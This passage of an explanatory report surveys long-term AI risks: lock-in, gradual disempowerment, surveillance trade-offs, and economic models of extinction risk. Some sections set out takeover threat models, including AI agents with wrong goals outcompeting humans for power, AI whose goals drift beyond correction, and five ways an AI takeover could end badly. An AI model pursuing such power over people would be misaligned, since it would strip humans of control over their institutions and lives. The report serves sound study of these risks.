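4. It regularly reloads the original version to check that the working copies, which keep learning, haven't drifted from their goals.

The last step would be like asking James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they meant by the United States Constitution instead of leaving the Supreme Court to interpret it. Two rival powers could make a treaty permanent in the same way, provided each could verify that the other's machines would obey it.

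The commenter who raised the point about many groups doubts that this would last forever. An AI system that keeps gathering evidence may come to interpret its own concepts differently, and a system that sometimes acts at random may eventually let people escape. Reloading the original system only partly solves the problem of changing concepts. For example, a system trained in 2040 to protect "private letters" might have no clear way to decide whether that protection covers a device that reads people's intentions from their faces. But a regime could keep everyone under surveillance despite many small shifts in meaning.

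#### First claims on space

Whoever first settles a star system might be able to hold it against much stronger attackers. Attackers would have to cross light years and hit targets they could hardly locate, while defenders could surround themselves with dust clouds or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers wanted. If settlers can hold what they claim, the first division of space could last indefinitely. Most of space would go to whoever was most powerful when settlement began under a "finders keepers" rule, or to whoever was richest if it were auctioned.

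Settlement could begin soon after advanced AI arrives. Forethought estimates that the Sun gives out enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft at close to light speed to every star system in the Milky Way and to every other galaxy within reach. It is much less certain that defenders would have the advantage. On Earth, castles and trenches each favoured defenders until attackers found a way round them.

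#### From ten years to for ever

A government could entrench itself indefinitely without having permanent power at the start. It might secure its rule for 10 years, use that time to secure the next 20, and use those to secure the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the periods kept doubling, the government would have ruled for more than 10,000 years by the end of the tenth.

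Longer steps alone wouldn't let a government rule for ever. If each step carried a 10% risk of losing power, the government would have a 35% chance of completing ten steps and less than a 1% chance of completing fifty. If the risk started at 10% and halved with each step, it would have about an 81% chance of ruling for ever. The sceptic's case therefore depends on whether technology can keep making a ruler's hold on power more secure, and no ruler has yet had technology that could do this.

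MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a review of the series, accepts most of the argument that events this century could have lasting effects, but finds no evidence that anyone can predict whether those effects will be good. Immortal rulers, for example, might become wiser because they would have longer to learn from their mistakes. This gap is serious because justifying the protection of privacy for the sake of the distant future requires showing both that its loss might last and that a world without it would probably still be worse in a million years.

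MacAskill answers that people who want to prevent an AI takeover for the sake of the distant future already make this kind of judgment, because they assume a civilisation run by machines would be worse than a human one. It would be odd to trust that judgment but refuse to say whether a permanent dictatorship would be worse than a democracy.

### Surviving and flourishing

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) compares how much people could gain by making survival more likely with how much they could gain by improving the future if they survive. The expected value of the future is roughly *S* × *F*. *S* ("surviving") is the chance of avoiding a future worth almost nothing. *F* ("flourishing") is the average value of the future if humanity does avoid that, as a percentage of the best that people could realistically achieve.

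MacAskill uses 80% for *S* and 10% for *F* as an illustration, and says these figures are close to his own views. Guaranteeing survival would then add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the value of the best future. Making every surviving future as good as the best would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising *F* from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all risk to survival. The other rows come from Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement to the series.

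| *S* | *F* | Gain from certain survival | Gain from the best possible future | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25% | 90.25% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 98.01% | 9,801 |

Flourishing has more room for improvement than survival whenever *S* is higher than *F*. In a comment on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, MacAskill points out that if *F* is 10%, this part of the argument holds as long as the risk of existential catastrophe is below 90%, though it weakens as the risk rises.

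The supplement adds that people who prevent a catastrophe have probably saved a badly run world. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with *F* at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with *F* at 1% and a 38% risk. The average *F* is 10%. But if someone's work prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world is the badly run one, so the expected *F* of the world they saved is only 1.9%.

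These figures measure how much there is to gain, not how much anyone can achieve by trying. MacAskill considers the second question the weakest part of his case, so he claims only that flourishing is roughly as important a priority as survival. A single company or country can help prevent extinction by stockpiling protective equipment or funding AI safety research, while rules about space or the rights of digital minds need international agreement. Another commenter on *Against Maxipok* expects the United States, China and Russia to find it much easier to agree not to end the world than to agree on which values should last. But survival should also attract more support without help from longtermists, since hardly anyone wants to die, and Forethought guesses that flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as survival.

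The low figure for *F* is relative to the best possible future. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, held on an online forum in 2026, Moorhouse stresses that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best could still be far happier and freer than the present world. Most of the missing value may consist of things nobody has yet imagined. So the 72% is not an estimate of how much value people would lose by losing their privacy, quiet and time to think. People could restore all three and still have a future worth about 10% of the best if it lacked other valuable things.

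The review objects that a product of factors between 0 and 1 can never be negative, but a civilisation that mistreated digital minds across the galaxy might be worse than no civilisation. If such futures are likely, giving humanity more power and resources could do harm. That possibility strengthens the case for caring about the quality of the future but weakens the case for helping humanity expand before it has dealt with that danger.

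### Which losses could become permanent

MacAskill and Assadi want longtermists to work on "grand challenges", which are events where people's decisions could raise or lower the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. For a possible permanent loss, that change is the reduction in probability that decisions could achieve, multiplied by the fraction of all future value the loss would destroy. A permanent 2% loss would just qualify if better decisions could make it 5 percentage points less likely, because 5% of 2% is 0.1%.

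Forethought doesn't apply this threshold to privacy, temporal space, quiet or exclusive goods. This report applies it to them below, using invented percentages to show how the test works.

If the value of the future grows with the resources people use, a loss confined to Earth can't matter on the scale of the whole future, even if it lasts forever, because Earth would be one planet in a civilisation spread over as many as 10²² star systems. A loss has to spread with civilisation to matter that much. Losses caused by rules can spread this way, because settlers take their laws and machines with them, but the loss of a particular lake or forest is confined to Earth.

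| Loss | What could make it permanent | Reduction in its probability | Lasting loss of value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | An AI-enforced constitution that requires constant monitoring | 5 points | 4% | 0.2% |
| Temporal space | Institutions that never wait for slower minds | 5 points | 2% | 0.1% |
| Quiet | A universal rule or design that prevents people from being alone | 0.1 points | 1% | 0.001% |
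| Exclusive goods on Earth | Inherited ownership that nobody can challenge | 20 points | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| First claims on space | Territory that bad owners can defend | 5 points | 20% | 1% |

Privacy is the most plausible candidate among the losses people would notice in daily life. A system that enforces a constitution has to detect anyone who builds machines to overthrow it, so monitoring is part of the mechanism. A ruler who could design citizens to be loyal wouldn't need to watch them, as MacAskill notes, but those citizens would have lost something more important than privacy. The result is still fragile, because if better decisions could lower the probability of permanent surveillance by only half a percentage point, the product would fall to 0.02%, well below the threshold.

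Temporal space is a borderline case. If most future minds are digital, they might run as fast as the machines around them, and few would ever need more time. A permanent rule that made no allowance for slow minds would then harm only a small minority. People have a stronger reason to want extra time during the few years in which they might make permanent decisions. Participants in the discussion with Moorhouse disagreed about when extra time would help most. One would rather have an international pause in AI development in two years than now, because AI systems could by then help people think through the hardest questions. Another replied that AI may speed up mathematics and science much more than philosophy and long-term strategy, so waiting could leave people with powerful machines and poor advice about how to use them.

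Quiet easily fails the test because later generations could restore it with ordinary noise limits and off switches, and no ruler has much reason to stop them.

The best lake on Earth is an exclusive good, but who owns it barely affects the total value of the future, even if one family keeps it for a million years. The stars are exclusive goods too, and a change of owner is only a transfer if both owners would use them equally well. But the future loses value if the first owners of the stars would waste them, for instance in a contest to be the richest, or would use them to cause suffering.

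MacAskill and Assadi suggest a temporary ban on claiming or settling resources in space, so that nobody divides them up in a hurry. The review warns that an early space treaty could backfire if people would have written a better one later with help from much more capable AI. That is a good argument against a permanent treaty, but a ban with a fixed end date would still allow a better treaty later.

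## How the losses and the catastrophes cause or prevent each other

Extinction, lock-in and the lesser losses can affect one another, though this report has mostly treated them separately so far. Preventing one harm can cause another. The earlier example of a world government that ended the terrorist threat but left people with lastingly less freedom is probably realistic in this respect. Harms can also share a cause. For example, whatever makes a nurse's work worthless may also make it harder for her to get rid of a bad government.

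### Unemployment and extinction

Many people find AI unemployment realistic and AI extinction far-fetched, while some who fear extinction hardly care about jobs. Grace (2026), in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, argues that both groups are mostly worried about one problem. At a high level, she gives the argument for extinction in three steps:

1. People will build AI that can do everything better than humans.
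2. They will turn it into agents, which act independently in the world to get what they want.
3. They will fail to make those agents want the right things.

People find it harder to get resources and use them for their own ends when more capable agents have different goals. An AI that deliberately killed everyone would be an extreme case of this. Humans usually turn ability into power by earning wages, investing, making alliances, persuading others and taking part in politics, and more capable agents could beat them at all of these. Grace compares asking whether someone fears unemployment or extinction more to asking whether a driver wears a seatbelt to avoid going through the windscreen or to avoid dying.

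She accepts that losing wages alone would be a terrible upheaval but probably wouldn't lead to extinction. She argues, though, that people whom nobody would employ for anything are unlikely to remain good at political strategy and persuasion. Power doesn't always depend on ability. Politicians in many democracies court pensioners, who earn no wages, because they vote and own property. But the officials who count pensioners' votes and the police who protect their homes expect to be old themselves. Machines in those jobs would protect pensioners only if someone had given them that goal.

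Mass job loss and human extinction can also each happen without the other. AI that cared about people could take every job and keep everyone safe. A very capable hostile AI could kill everyone while unemployment was still low, so low unemployment is poor evidence that people are safe.

Two days earlier, in *AI: cognitive labor glut + new guys*, Grace had written that AI differs from older technologies because it is making thinking cheap and plentiful, and may make its ownership much less equal. Everyone is born with one brain's worth of thinking, and even people who sell much of it to an employer keep some to look after their own interests. A citizen might use that share to read a proposed pension rule, but it will give them little protection if the insurer who wants the rule can buy a million times as much thinking.

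The other change is the arrival of what Grace calls "new guys", agents with aims of their own. Until now, the only way to make one with much influence was to have a child, so their number grew slowly and newcomers had a lot in common with everyone else. People can copy AI agents in huge numbers without knowing very well what those agents value.

Grace thinks that abundant thinking or new AI agents alone would probably not be an extinction risk, and that abundant thinking without the agents would be "actively great". The danger is that most of the new thinking will belong to the new agents. This suggests building AI that answers questions and designs drugs but has no agenda. Grace doubts that developers will stop there, because an agent that works by itself is worth more than a tool that somebody has to operate.

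### Losing power without a takeover

Grace's argument relies on agents with the wrong aims. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control even if no AI system ever planned to take it. They ask why economies, states and cultures serve people at all, and answer that these systems need human labour and thought. The argument runs roughly as follows:

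1. People steer institutions deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. They also influence them simply by being needed. Firms need workers, states need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and cultures need people to create and pass on ideas.
2. AI becomes better and cheaper at this work. Firms and states that keep using humans fall behind, so they replace them one task at a time.
3. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to keep them healthy, educated and content.
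4. Deliberate steering weakens too, because machines make decisions too quickly and in too complicated a way for voters or officials to follow.
5. Each loss makes the others worse. Companies can spend the profits of automation on lobbying for laws that allow more of it, and machine-made culture can persuade people to welcome those laws.
6. In the end, people can't command enough resources to change course, or possibly even to stay alive.

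Nobody has to intend this. Butterick, in *Extinction-level capitalism*, compares such processes to the Colorado River, which carved the Grand Canyon by flowing downhill. His example is the mechanical tomato harvester. It did what its designers intended, and because it worked so well and only large growers could afford it, the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973.

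States funded mainly by oil are the closest existing parallel to states that would be funded mainly by AI. Economists call them rentier states because they get more of their income from a resource than from taxing their people's work. Qatar, Saudi Arabia and their neighbours tax citizens lightly and give them housing, healthcare, education and public jobs, but these countries are ruled by hereditary monarchs. Citizens can be comfortable and still have little say in how their country is run. In the United States, according to Butterick, income taxes supplied 48% of federal revenue in 2023 and payroll taxes another 36%. If a few AI companies supplied most of that revenue instead, politicians would have more reason to please those companies and less to please workers.

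The parallel with oil is weaker evidence than it looks. Venezuela, one of Butterick's examples of a democracy ruined by oil, lived on oil throughout its roughly forty years as a democracy. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and still has them. Oil money doesn't end democracy by itself, though it can help a leader who wants to end it. The parallel also understates the danger, because even an oil monarchy needs human police, clerks and soldiers, and a state with enough capable machines could do without them too.

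Butterick, a lawyer who represents plaintiffs suing AI companies, expects the companies to hand out food, healthcare and other "goodies" themselves, like the owners of old company towns. People would then have less legal protection. The First Amendment stops the American government from taking away someone's unemployment benefit for insulting it, but a company could cut off a customer who insulted it. Nineteenth-century workers could fight their employers because the employers needed their labor, but people who depended on an AI company's gifts would have nothing to withhold. It is less clear why governments would let companies take over welfare. The Gulf monarchies fund it themselves because it keeps their citizens loyal.

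### Where privacy and time come in

People who are losing influence can still resist, and privacy helps them do it. Protest organisers have to find one another without the government noticing, because a protest isn't safe until it is large. Cheap automated surveillance could reveal their plan when only a dozen people know about it. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-run security forces to make uprisings much less threatening to governments, which would then lose one of their oldest reasons to treat citizens tolerably.

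Human soldiers can also refuse orders. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead troops against the protesters in Beijing, and in August 1991 elite Soviet troops declined to storm the Russian parliament. The Soviet coup collapsed, but in Beijing other units obeyed and killed at least hundreds of people. Disobedience is therefore an unreliable check, and replacing soldiers with machines might remove it completely. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether automated weapons can leave room for such refusal, and suggests that keeping humans in command may make everyone safer, even when those humans are on the enemy's side.

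Resistance also takes time. Suppose a government lets an AI system revise its benefit rules every week, and a claimant sues over one of them. If the court takes two years, the system will have revised the rules about a hundred times before the judgment. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment* (2026) describes how this could get worse as institutions come to see slow human deliberation as inefficient and delegate more to machines. People then get less practice at making decisions, so their deliberation seems even less worthwhile, until they can no longer challenge the machines effectively.

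People's judgment could change before machines replace them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that workers will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If these teams win because they're faster, but their work reflects values that humans working alone would not have expressed, much important work could drift from what people want while humans still hold the jobs.

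A loss of privacy or time that seems tolerable on its own can remove the means of correcting something worse. It could be hard to tell that this had happened. Sienicki and Sienicki note that formal authority could outlast real influence, so a parliament could still meet every week when people were no longer in charge.

### Who would actually lose power

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes written after two days with the paper, makes the most detailed case against it. The argument depends on whether AI is aligned, meaning that it reliably does what the people it serves want. The notes accept that people will stop earning wages, but argue that humans will still own the machines. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, competition among easily copied AI workers may drive those wages down to the cost of their computing, and governments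 can tax whatever is left. The result would be extreme inequality among humans, with some of them still in control.

This is a good reply to the claim that everyone would lose economic power, but it is less reassuring for people who own little and would live on state payments. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on state payments has no other means of support if they stop. Redistribution can replace wages, as Kulveit and colleagues recognise, but people would then rely on the state rather than the economy to protect them, and the state's own need for them is shrinking.

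The dozens of people who run the leading governments and AI companies might also see the danger coming, because aligned AI advisers could truthfully warn them before they lost control. It is hard to see why they would all keep competing until none of them had any power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* estimates that a world where all humans lose power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

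One possible reply is that people can lose power while formally keeping it, as Britain's kings did. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs still collects taxes in the king's name, though he has no say in how they are set or spent. But this was hardly a quiet, gradual change. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I in 1649, and James II fled an invasion in 1688. The history shows that rulers can keep their titles after losing power, but it is much weaker evidence that they fail to notice the loss.

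For people who have no say in decisions, it may matter little whether AI or a small group of billionaires makes them. It matters more in the long run, because human rulers might later share power or use it well. But handing decisions to AI could be an improvement if the AI is aligned, because humans are often selfish and badly informed. People who object only to bad results would then have little reason to resist, though people who value self-government for its own sake would still have one. Everyone has a reason to make sure humans can take back control, in case they were wrong about the AI.

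People also disagree about whether they can wait for clearer evidence. A slow loss of power should be easier to notice and study than a sudden coup, and people could use AI to help fix it. But their bargaining power would fall as the evidence improved. A general strike, for example, would achieve nothing by the time it was clear that the economy no longer needed workers.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička argues that the scenario includes feedback that makes the danger grow but leaves out conflict and other feedback that would slow it. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are educated professionals, who may organise better than weavers could. The United States,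 China and the European Union also have different institutions, so the same loss of power need not happen everywhere.

The Luddites failed to stop the machines, and Parliament made breaking them a capital crime in 1812. The screenwriters were able to win restrictions on AI because studios still needed scripts from them. These examples suggest only that resistance is most likely to work early, while employers and governments still depend on people. The case that most people could lose their political power is considerably stronger than the case that all humans would, and it doesn't require AI to be badly misaligned.

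### The urn of inventions

Privacy helps people resist a bad government, but it can also help someone build a weapon. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, with mixed or moderately harmful effects. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

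Nuclear weapons could have been such a technology. Making one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments couldn't have confiscated every battery and window pane, and scientists would have kept rediscovering the secret. Somebody would have destroyed a city for money, revenge or curiosity, and others would have followed.

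The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States can't watch people closely enough to stop nearly every serious crime in advance.
- No global authority can reliably solve conflicts between states when their vital interests are at stake.
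- People and governments have many different motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false. If it is true, even a tiny fraction of the population could do enormous damage. Suppose one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy. Among 8.3 billion people, that is 8,300 attackers, and if police stopped 99.9% of them, about eight cities would still be destroyed. Persuading half the attackers to give up would help much less than it seems, because if a weapon were powerful enough, one remaining attacker might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

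Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes suspicious ones to human officers, who can question the wearer or send a drone. The system blurs intimate body parts. Both people and machines watch the officers for abuse. At $140 a year per person, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world output.

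Because attackers are rare, the system would mostly catch innocent people. If it flagged one innocent person in 1,000 in a year, there would be about 1,000 innocent suspects for every real attacker. Bostrom expects that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for each plotter. That prediction is plausible, since people would be frightened, but public support wouldn't make the policy just.

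Watching citizens would also do little about dangers that come from states. Bostrom mentions a race to build superintelligence, in which a leading developer must choose between launching an unsafe system and losing the lead to someone more reckless. A government could still run that race even if all its citizens wore cameras. Solving this problem requires agreement between rivals, which is why Bostrom also calls for much stronger global governance.

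### Surveillance that nobody can end

A surveillance system that can find bomb-makers can also find opposition organisers. Bostrom accepts that the Panopticon could help despots survive rebellions, let an intolerant majority crush unusual ways of life, and make ordinary people too cautious to say anything provocative. A world government that fell into the wrong hands might prevent anyone from trying an alternative. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, these dangers would be greater, because a state that no longer needed its citizens' work would have less to lose by using the system against them.

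Suppose surveillance removes a 1% risk of extinction but might produce a permanent autocracy that destroys 80% of the future's value. It improves the expected value of the future only if it raises the chance of that autocracy by less than 1.25 percentage points. Nobody can estimate either probability that precisely, so this calculation can't settle whether the surveillance is justified, but it shows that someone who prioritizes preventing extinction may still have strong reasons to defend privacy.

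Bostrom's definition of devastation makes the comparison harder still, because it includes disasters from which humanity could recover. He counts any disaster at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, about 1.2 billion today, or a halving of world output for more than a decade. Longtermists, who care mainly about the very long-term future, might prefer such a disaster to a surveillance state that could last forever. People who care mainly about those now alive would be more likely to accept the surveillance, since it might save more than a billion lives. This can reverse the two groups' usual positions.

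A government could build the system and leave it switched off until it was needed. It would build early because the work would take years, and a warning might come only hours or days before an attack. Critics call such a system "turnkey totalitarianism" because a later ruler would only have to switch it on. Bostrom replies that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a much worse one begun in panic. That could happen, but governments have often kept emergency powers and used them for other purposes.

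Better design could reduce the conflict. Under "structured transparency", several independent bodies have to agree before anyone can search the data, and each search reveals only what the searcher legitimately needs. A company that makes DNA to order could check each order against a list of dangerous sequences and report only a match, without revealing the rest of the customer's research. But if a court, a parliament and an ombudsman each hold a key to the data, the keys protect people only while those bodies stay independent, because a ruler who controls all three can open everything.

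Targeted monitoring is safer when a dangerous technology depends on something rare. Bostrom suggests background checks for staff in some biology laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies supply DNA instead of letting anyone make it at home with their own machine. These measures would affect thousands of scientists rather than billions of people. They would not work against a bomb made from glass and a battery, so the case for universal surveillance depends on how likely people are to invent something equally easy to use, and nobody has a good estimate of that likelihood.

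### Slowing AI

Slowing AI seems to help with almost every loss discussed so far. People would keep their jobs and present way of life for longer, safety researchers would have more time, and voters could secure a basic income or privacy laws while governments still depended on them. Bostrom recommends a more selective approach, differential technological development, which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect people, such as tools for detecting disease outbreaks. Even a short delay to a dangerous technology helps if the protection against it is ready first.

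Delay also leads to deaths. Roughly 60 million people die every year, and if advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, about six million more people would die if it arrived a year later. Bostrom uses the term "bleeding world" for this kind of steady loss, in which people die of ageing or suffer from problems that better technology could solve. A pause would also leave humanity exposed for longer to any natural disasters and pandemics that AI might help prevent.

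If only the most careful company slows down, a less careful one may take the lead and make a catastrophe more likely. An agreement among all the leading developers avoids this, but someone has to check that they keep it. For now, inspectors could concentrate on the large data centres that train the most capable systems, with little effect on anyone's private life. If better methods later allowed people to train dangerous systems on ordinary computers, enforcement might require inspecting homes and offices, and the conflict with privacy would return.

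Governments could also slow the development of independent AI agents while allowing AI tools for medicine and science. By Grace's reasoning, this policy would keep some of the benefits of cheap machine thinking and avoid much of the danger from new agents. The policy would be hard to maintain, since every company would gain by turning its tools into agents.

Other policies try to keep people powerful while AI advances. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of important decisions, taxing AI revenue, and giving people AI representatives to argue for their interests. Human oversight slows decisions, so any country that adopts it alone may fall behind. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing AI use before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. The timing makes sense, but the tax could itself make a government dependent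 on AI revenue, so people would need a legal right to the money, and that right would have to be hard for a later government to remove. Zvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks all the known options "seem horrible".

The table gives the likely direction of each policy's effects, judged from these arguments and not from measurements.

| Policy | Extinction or AI takeover | Permanent loss of people's political power | Privacy and time to respond | Medical and material gains |
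|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal surveillance | Less likely if individuals could build weapons of mass destruction; little help with an AI race | More likely | Severe loss of privacy | Unclear |
| Monitoring DNA orders and high-risk laboratories | Somewhat less likely | Little change | Small loss of privacy, mostly for scientists | Slight delay |
| Human approval of major AI decisions | Less likely if the humans understand them | Less likely | More time to respond | Some delay |
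| AI tax that funds a guaranteed income | Little change | Less likely if the income is legally secure | Little change | Slower growth, but more people share in it |
| International slowdown with inspections | Probably less likely | Probably less likely | More time; privacy depends on how far inspections reach | Delay |
| Slowdown by one careful developer | Could become more likely if a reckless rival leads | Unclear | Little change | Slight delay |

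## Weighing the losses for people alive today

Slowing AI would delay medical advances that some people alive now need to survive, but letting it go ahead puts the same people's lives at risk. They can weigh these dangers without taking a view about the distant future. Most attempts to do so leave out the loss of privacy, quiet and time to think.

In "Mourning a life without AI" (2025), Nikola Jurkovic, who works in AI safety, writes that he thinks AI will more likely than not kill everyone within 20 years. But he also sees some chance of a utopia in which people live for billions of years, so he expects AI to make his life longer and better on average. He mourns anyway, because he had hoped to raise a family in a world like today's.

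A simulation might let him do that after the old world was gone, but he doesn't want it. If the simulated children felt nothing, he would be raising "zombies". If they had feelings, he thinks it would be wrong to make them live in a worse world than the real one outside.

One commenter replied that Jurkovic's parents had also raised him for a world unlike their own. She put the chance of AI killing his family within 20 years far below 1%, so she thought he could have a family but didn't want one in that future. Her reply separates two losses that his essay combines, since dying would prevent him from raising children but a strange new world would only make him less willing to.

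### A 15% chance of utopia

Jurkovic imagines a button with a 60% chance of killing him and a 15% chance of sending him to a utopia for billions of years. He would be very scared to press it, even though its expected value is far higher than that of a normal life. A 15% chance of a billion years in utopia has an expected value of 150 million years.

A commenter asked what Jurkovic was taking the expected value of. Someone with a billion dollars and nothing else might sensibly refuse to bet it on a coin flip that could win two billion more, because the first billion matters most. The same may be true of years of life. Jurkovic doesn't say what happens in the other 25% of cases. If life goes on as before, pressing the button is worthwhile only if the utopia is worth more than five normal lives. At exactly five, the gamble is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.15 × 5 = 1 normal life, the same as refusing. Someone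 who thinks no life could be that much better than a good ordinary one has a reason other than fear to refuse.

Others objected that AI could also keep people alive in misery. One commenter would refuse to press a button that carried any chance of a thousand years of torture, even if the chance of utopia was 99.99%. Nobody could live by that rule, because almost every choice carries a tiny risk of terrible suffering. But a weaker version makes sense. If the torture were 10,000 times as bad as a normal life is good, a 0.01% chance of it would cancel out the value of one normal life.

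Another commenter said the right response was to improve the odds before pressing the button, and that they would press it more readily if they had just jumped out of an aeroplane without a parachute. Jurkovic replied that he had been comparing the button with living a normal life and then dying, and that he would devote his life to improving the odds if he could.

Some readers thought his grief would make no sense once utopia arrived, because everyone would see that life was better. Lederman's villagers are evidence against this, because they grieve for their old way of life but don't want it back.

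### What more wealth is worth

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which a journal published in 2024, asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster economic growth. In his model, the value of a year of life depends on how much a person consumes:

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1 − *γ*) / (1 − *γ*), or *ū* + log *c* if *γ* = 1.

Here *c* is consumption, with the American average today (about $40,000) set to 1, and death has a value of 0. The number *γ* measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. Jones chooses *ū* so that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times average consumption, in line with standard American estimates of the value of a life.

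If *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of value. If *γ* is 2, the formula becomes 7 − 1/*c*. A year of life today then has a value of 6, and no amount of wealth can raise that value above 7.

Jones first supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. If *γ* is 1, people should use the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer at a total extinction risk of about a third. If *γ* is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, which would make them 57% richer at a total risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, they shouldn't use it at all at either value of *γ*.

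He then treats extinction as a single risk at the start and compares AI with ordinary growth of 2% a year. The table gives the largest risk worth taking.

| *γ* | AI raises growth to 10% | AI makes consumption infinite at once | AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With *γ* at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, but longer lives justify a large one. Each extra year is lived at the full score of 6 or more, whereas extra consumption adds less and less value. Halving the death rate raises life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 200. After discounting, this makes the future worth a third more, which would justify a risk of 25% without any extra wealth.

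Jones's calculation also includes people born later, though it discounts the future. It gives the same figures if it includes only people alive now and they discount their own futures by 1% a year. Jones treats a 10% risk that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, which would lower the acceptable risks.

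### Paying to make AI safer

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, calculates how much people who care only about themselves should spend to reduce the risk. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person.

In his main case, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over the next ten years, and safety work could remove at most half of that risk. Spending a whole year's national output would achieve half of that maximum reduction. The best policy is still to spend 15.8% of output every year, though this lowers the risk only to 0.67%. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the best spending level averages 8.1% of output. It is zero in a third of them, mostly because the risk is tiny or the spending achieves little. For comparison,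 the United States gave up about 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%.

Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, similarly argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending to prevent catastrophes. They think democratic governments can't base policy on the longtermist argument, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation.

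Jones's method also puts a high dollar value on avoiding losses that kill nobody. If constant surveillance took away 1% of the value of a person's remaining life, avoiding it would be worth the same $100,000 as avoiding a 1% risk of death. But regulators have a standard figure for the value of a life, and the share of that value that depends on privacy is much harder to estimate.

The dangers may also arrive before the benefits. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that a few tasks that machines can't do could hold back growth for a long time, while an attacker with AI could do great harm by breaking one weak link, such as the financial system. That order would make AI less worthwhile for people who may not live long enough to benefit.

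### Prosperity without human control

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, set out how AI could lead to extinction or permanent human powerlessness. They use four probabilities: that AI able to do all economically valuable work better than humans arrives (*p*₁), that it takes over decisions (*p*₂), that its goals conflict with human wellbeing from the start (*p*₃), and that, if its goals are good at first, they later go wrong and it can't correct them (*p*₄). The chance of disaster is then

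*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ + *p*₁ × *p*₂ × (1 − *p*₃) × *p*₄.

With illustrative values of 90%, 50%, 20% and 30%, the first part is 9% and the second is 10.8%, for a total of 19.8%. In this example, more than half of the danger comes from AI that started out with good goals.

They describe five ways in which a takeover could end badly:

1. The AI doesn't care about people and uses the resources they need for something else.
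2. Its goal leaves out something people need to survive, such as oxygen.
3. Its goal includes something deadly, such as a new addictive drug that produces bliss.
4. Rapid growth has side effects that build up until they threaten humanity.
5. The AI stops working after people have come to depend on it completely.

In their main case, Growiec and Prettner find that building the AI is worthwhile only if the immediate risk of extinction is below about one in 100,000. This case assumes that growth rises from 1.75% a year to 30%, that people discount the future by 3% a year, and that *γ* is 2. If *γ* is 1, the limit rises to 45%, but people should still be willing to give up 87.5% of their consumption every year to remove a 10% risk.

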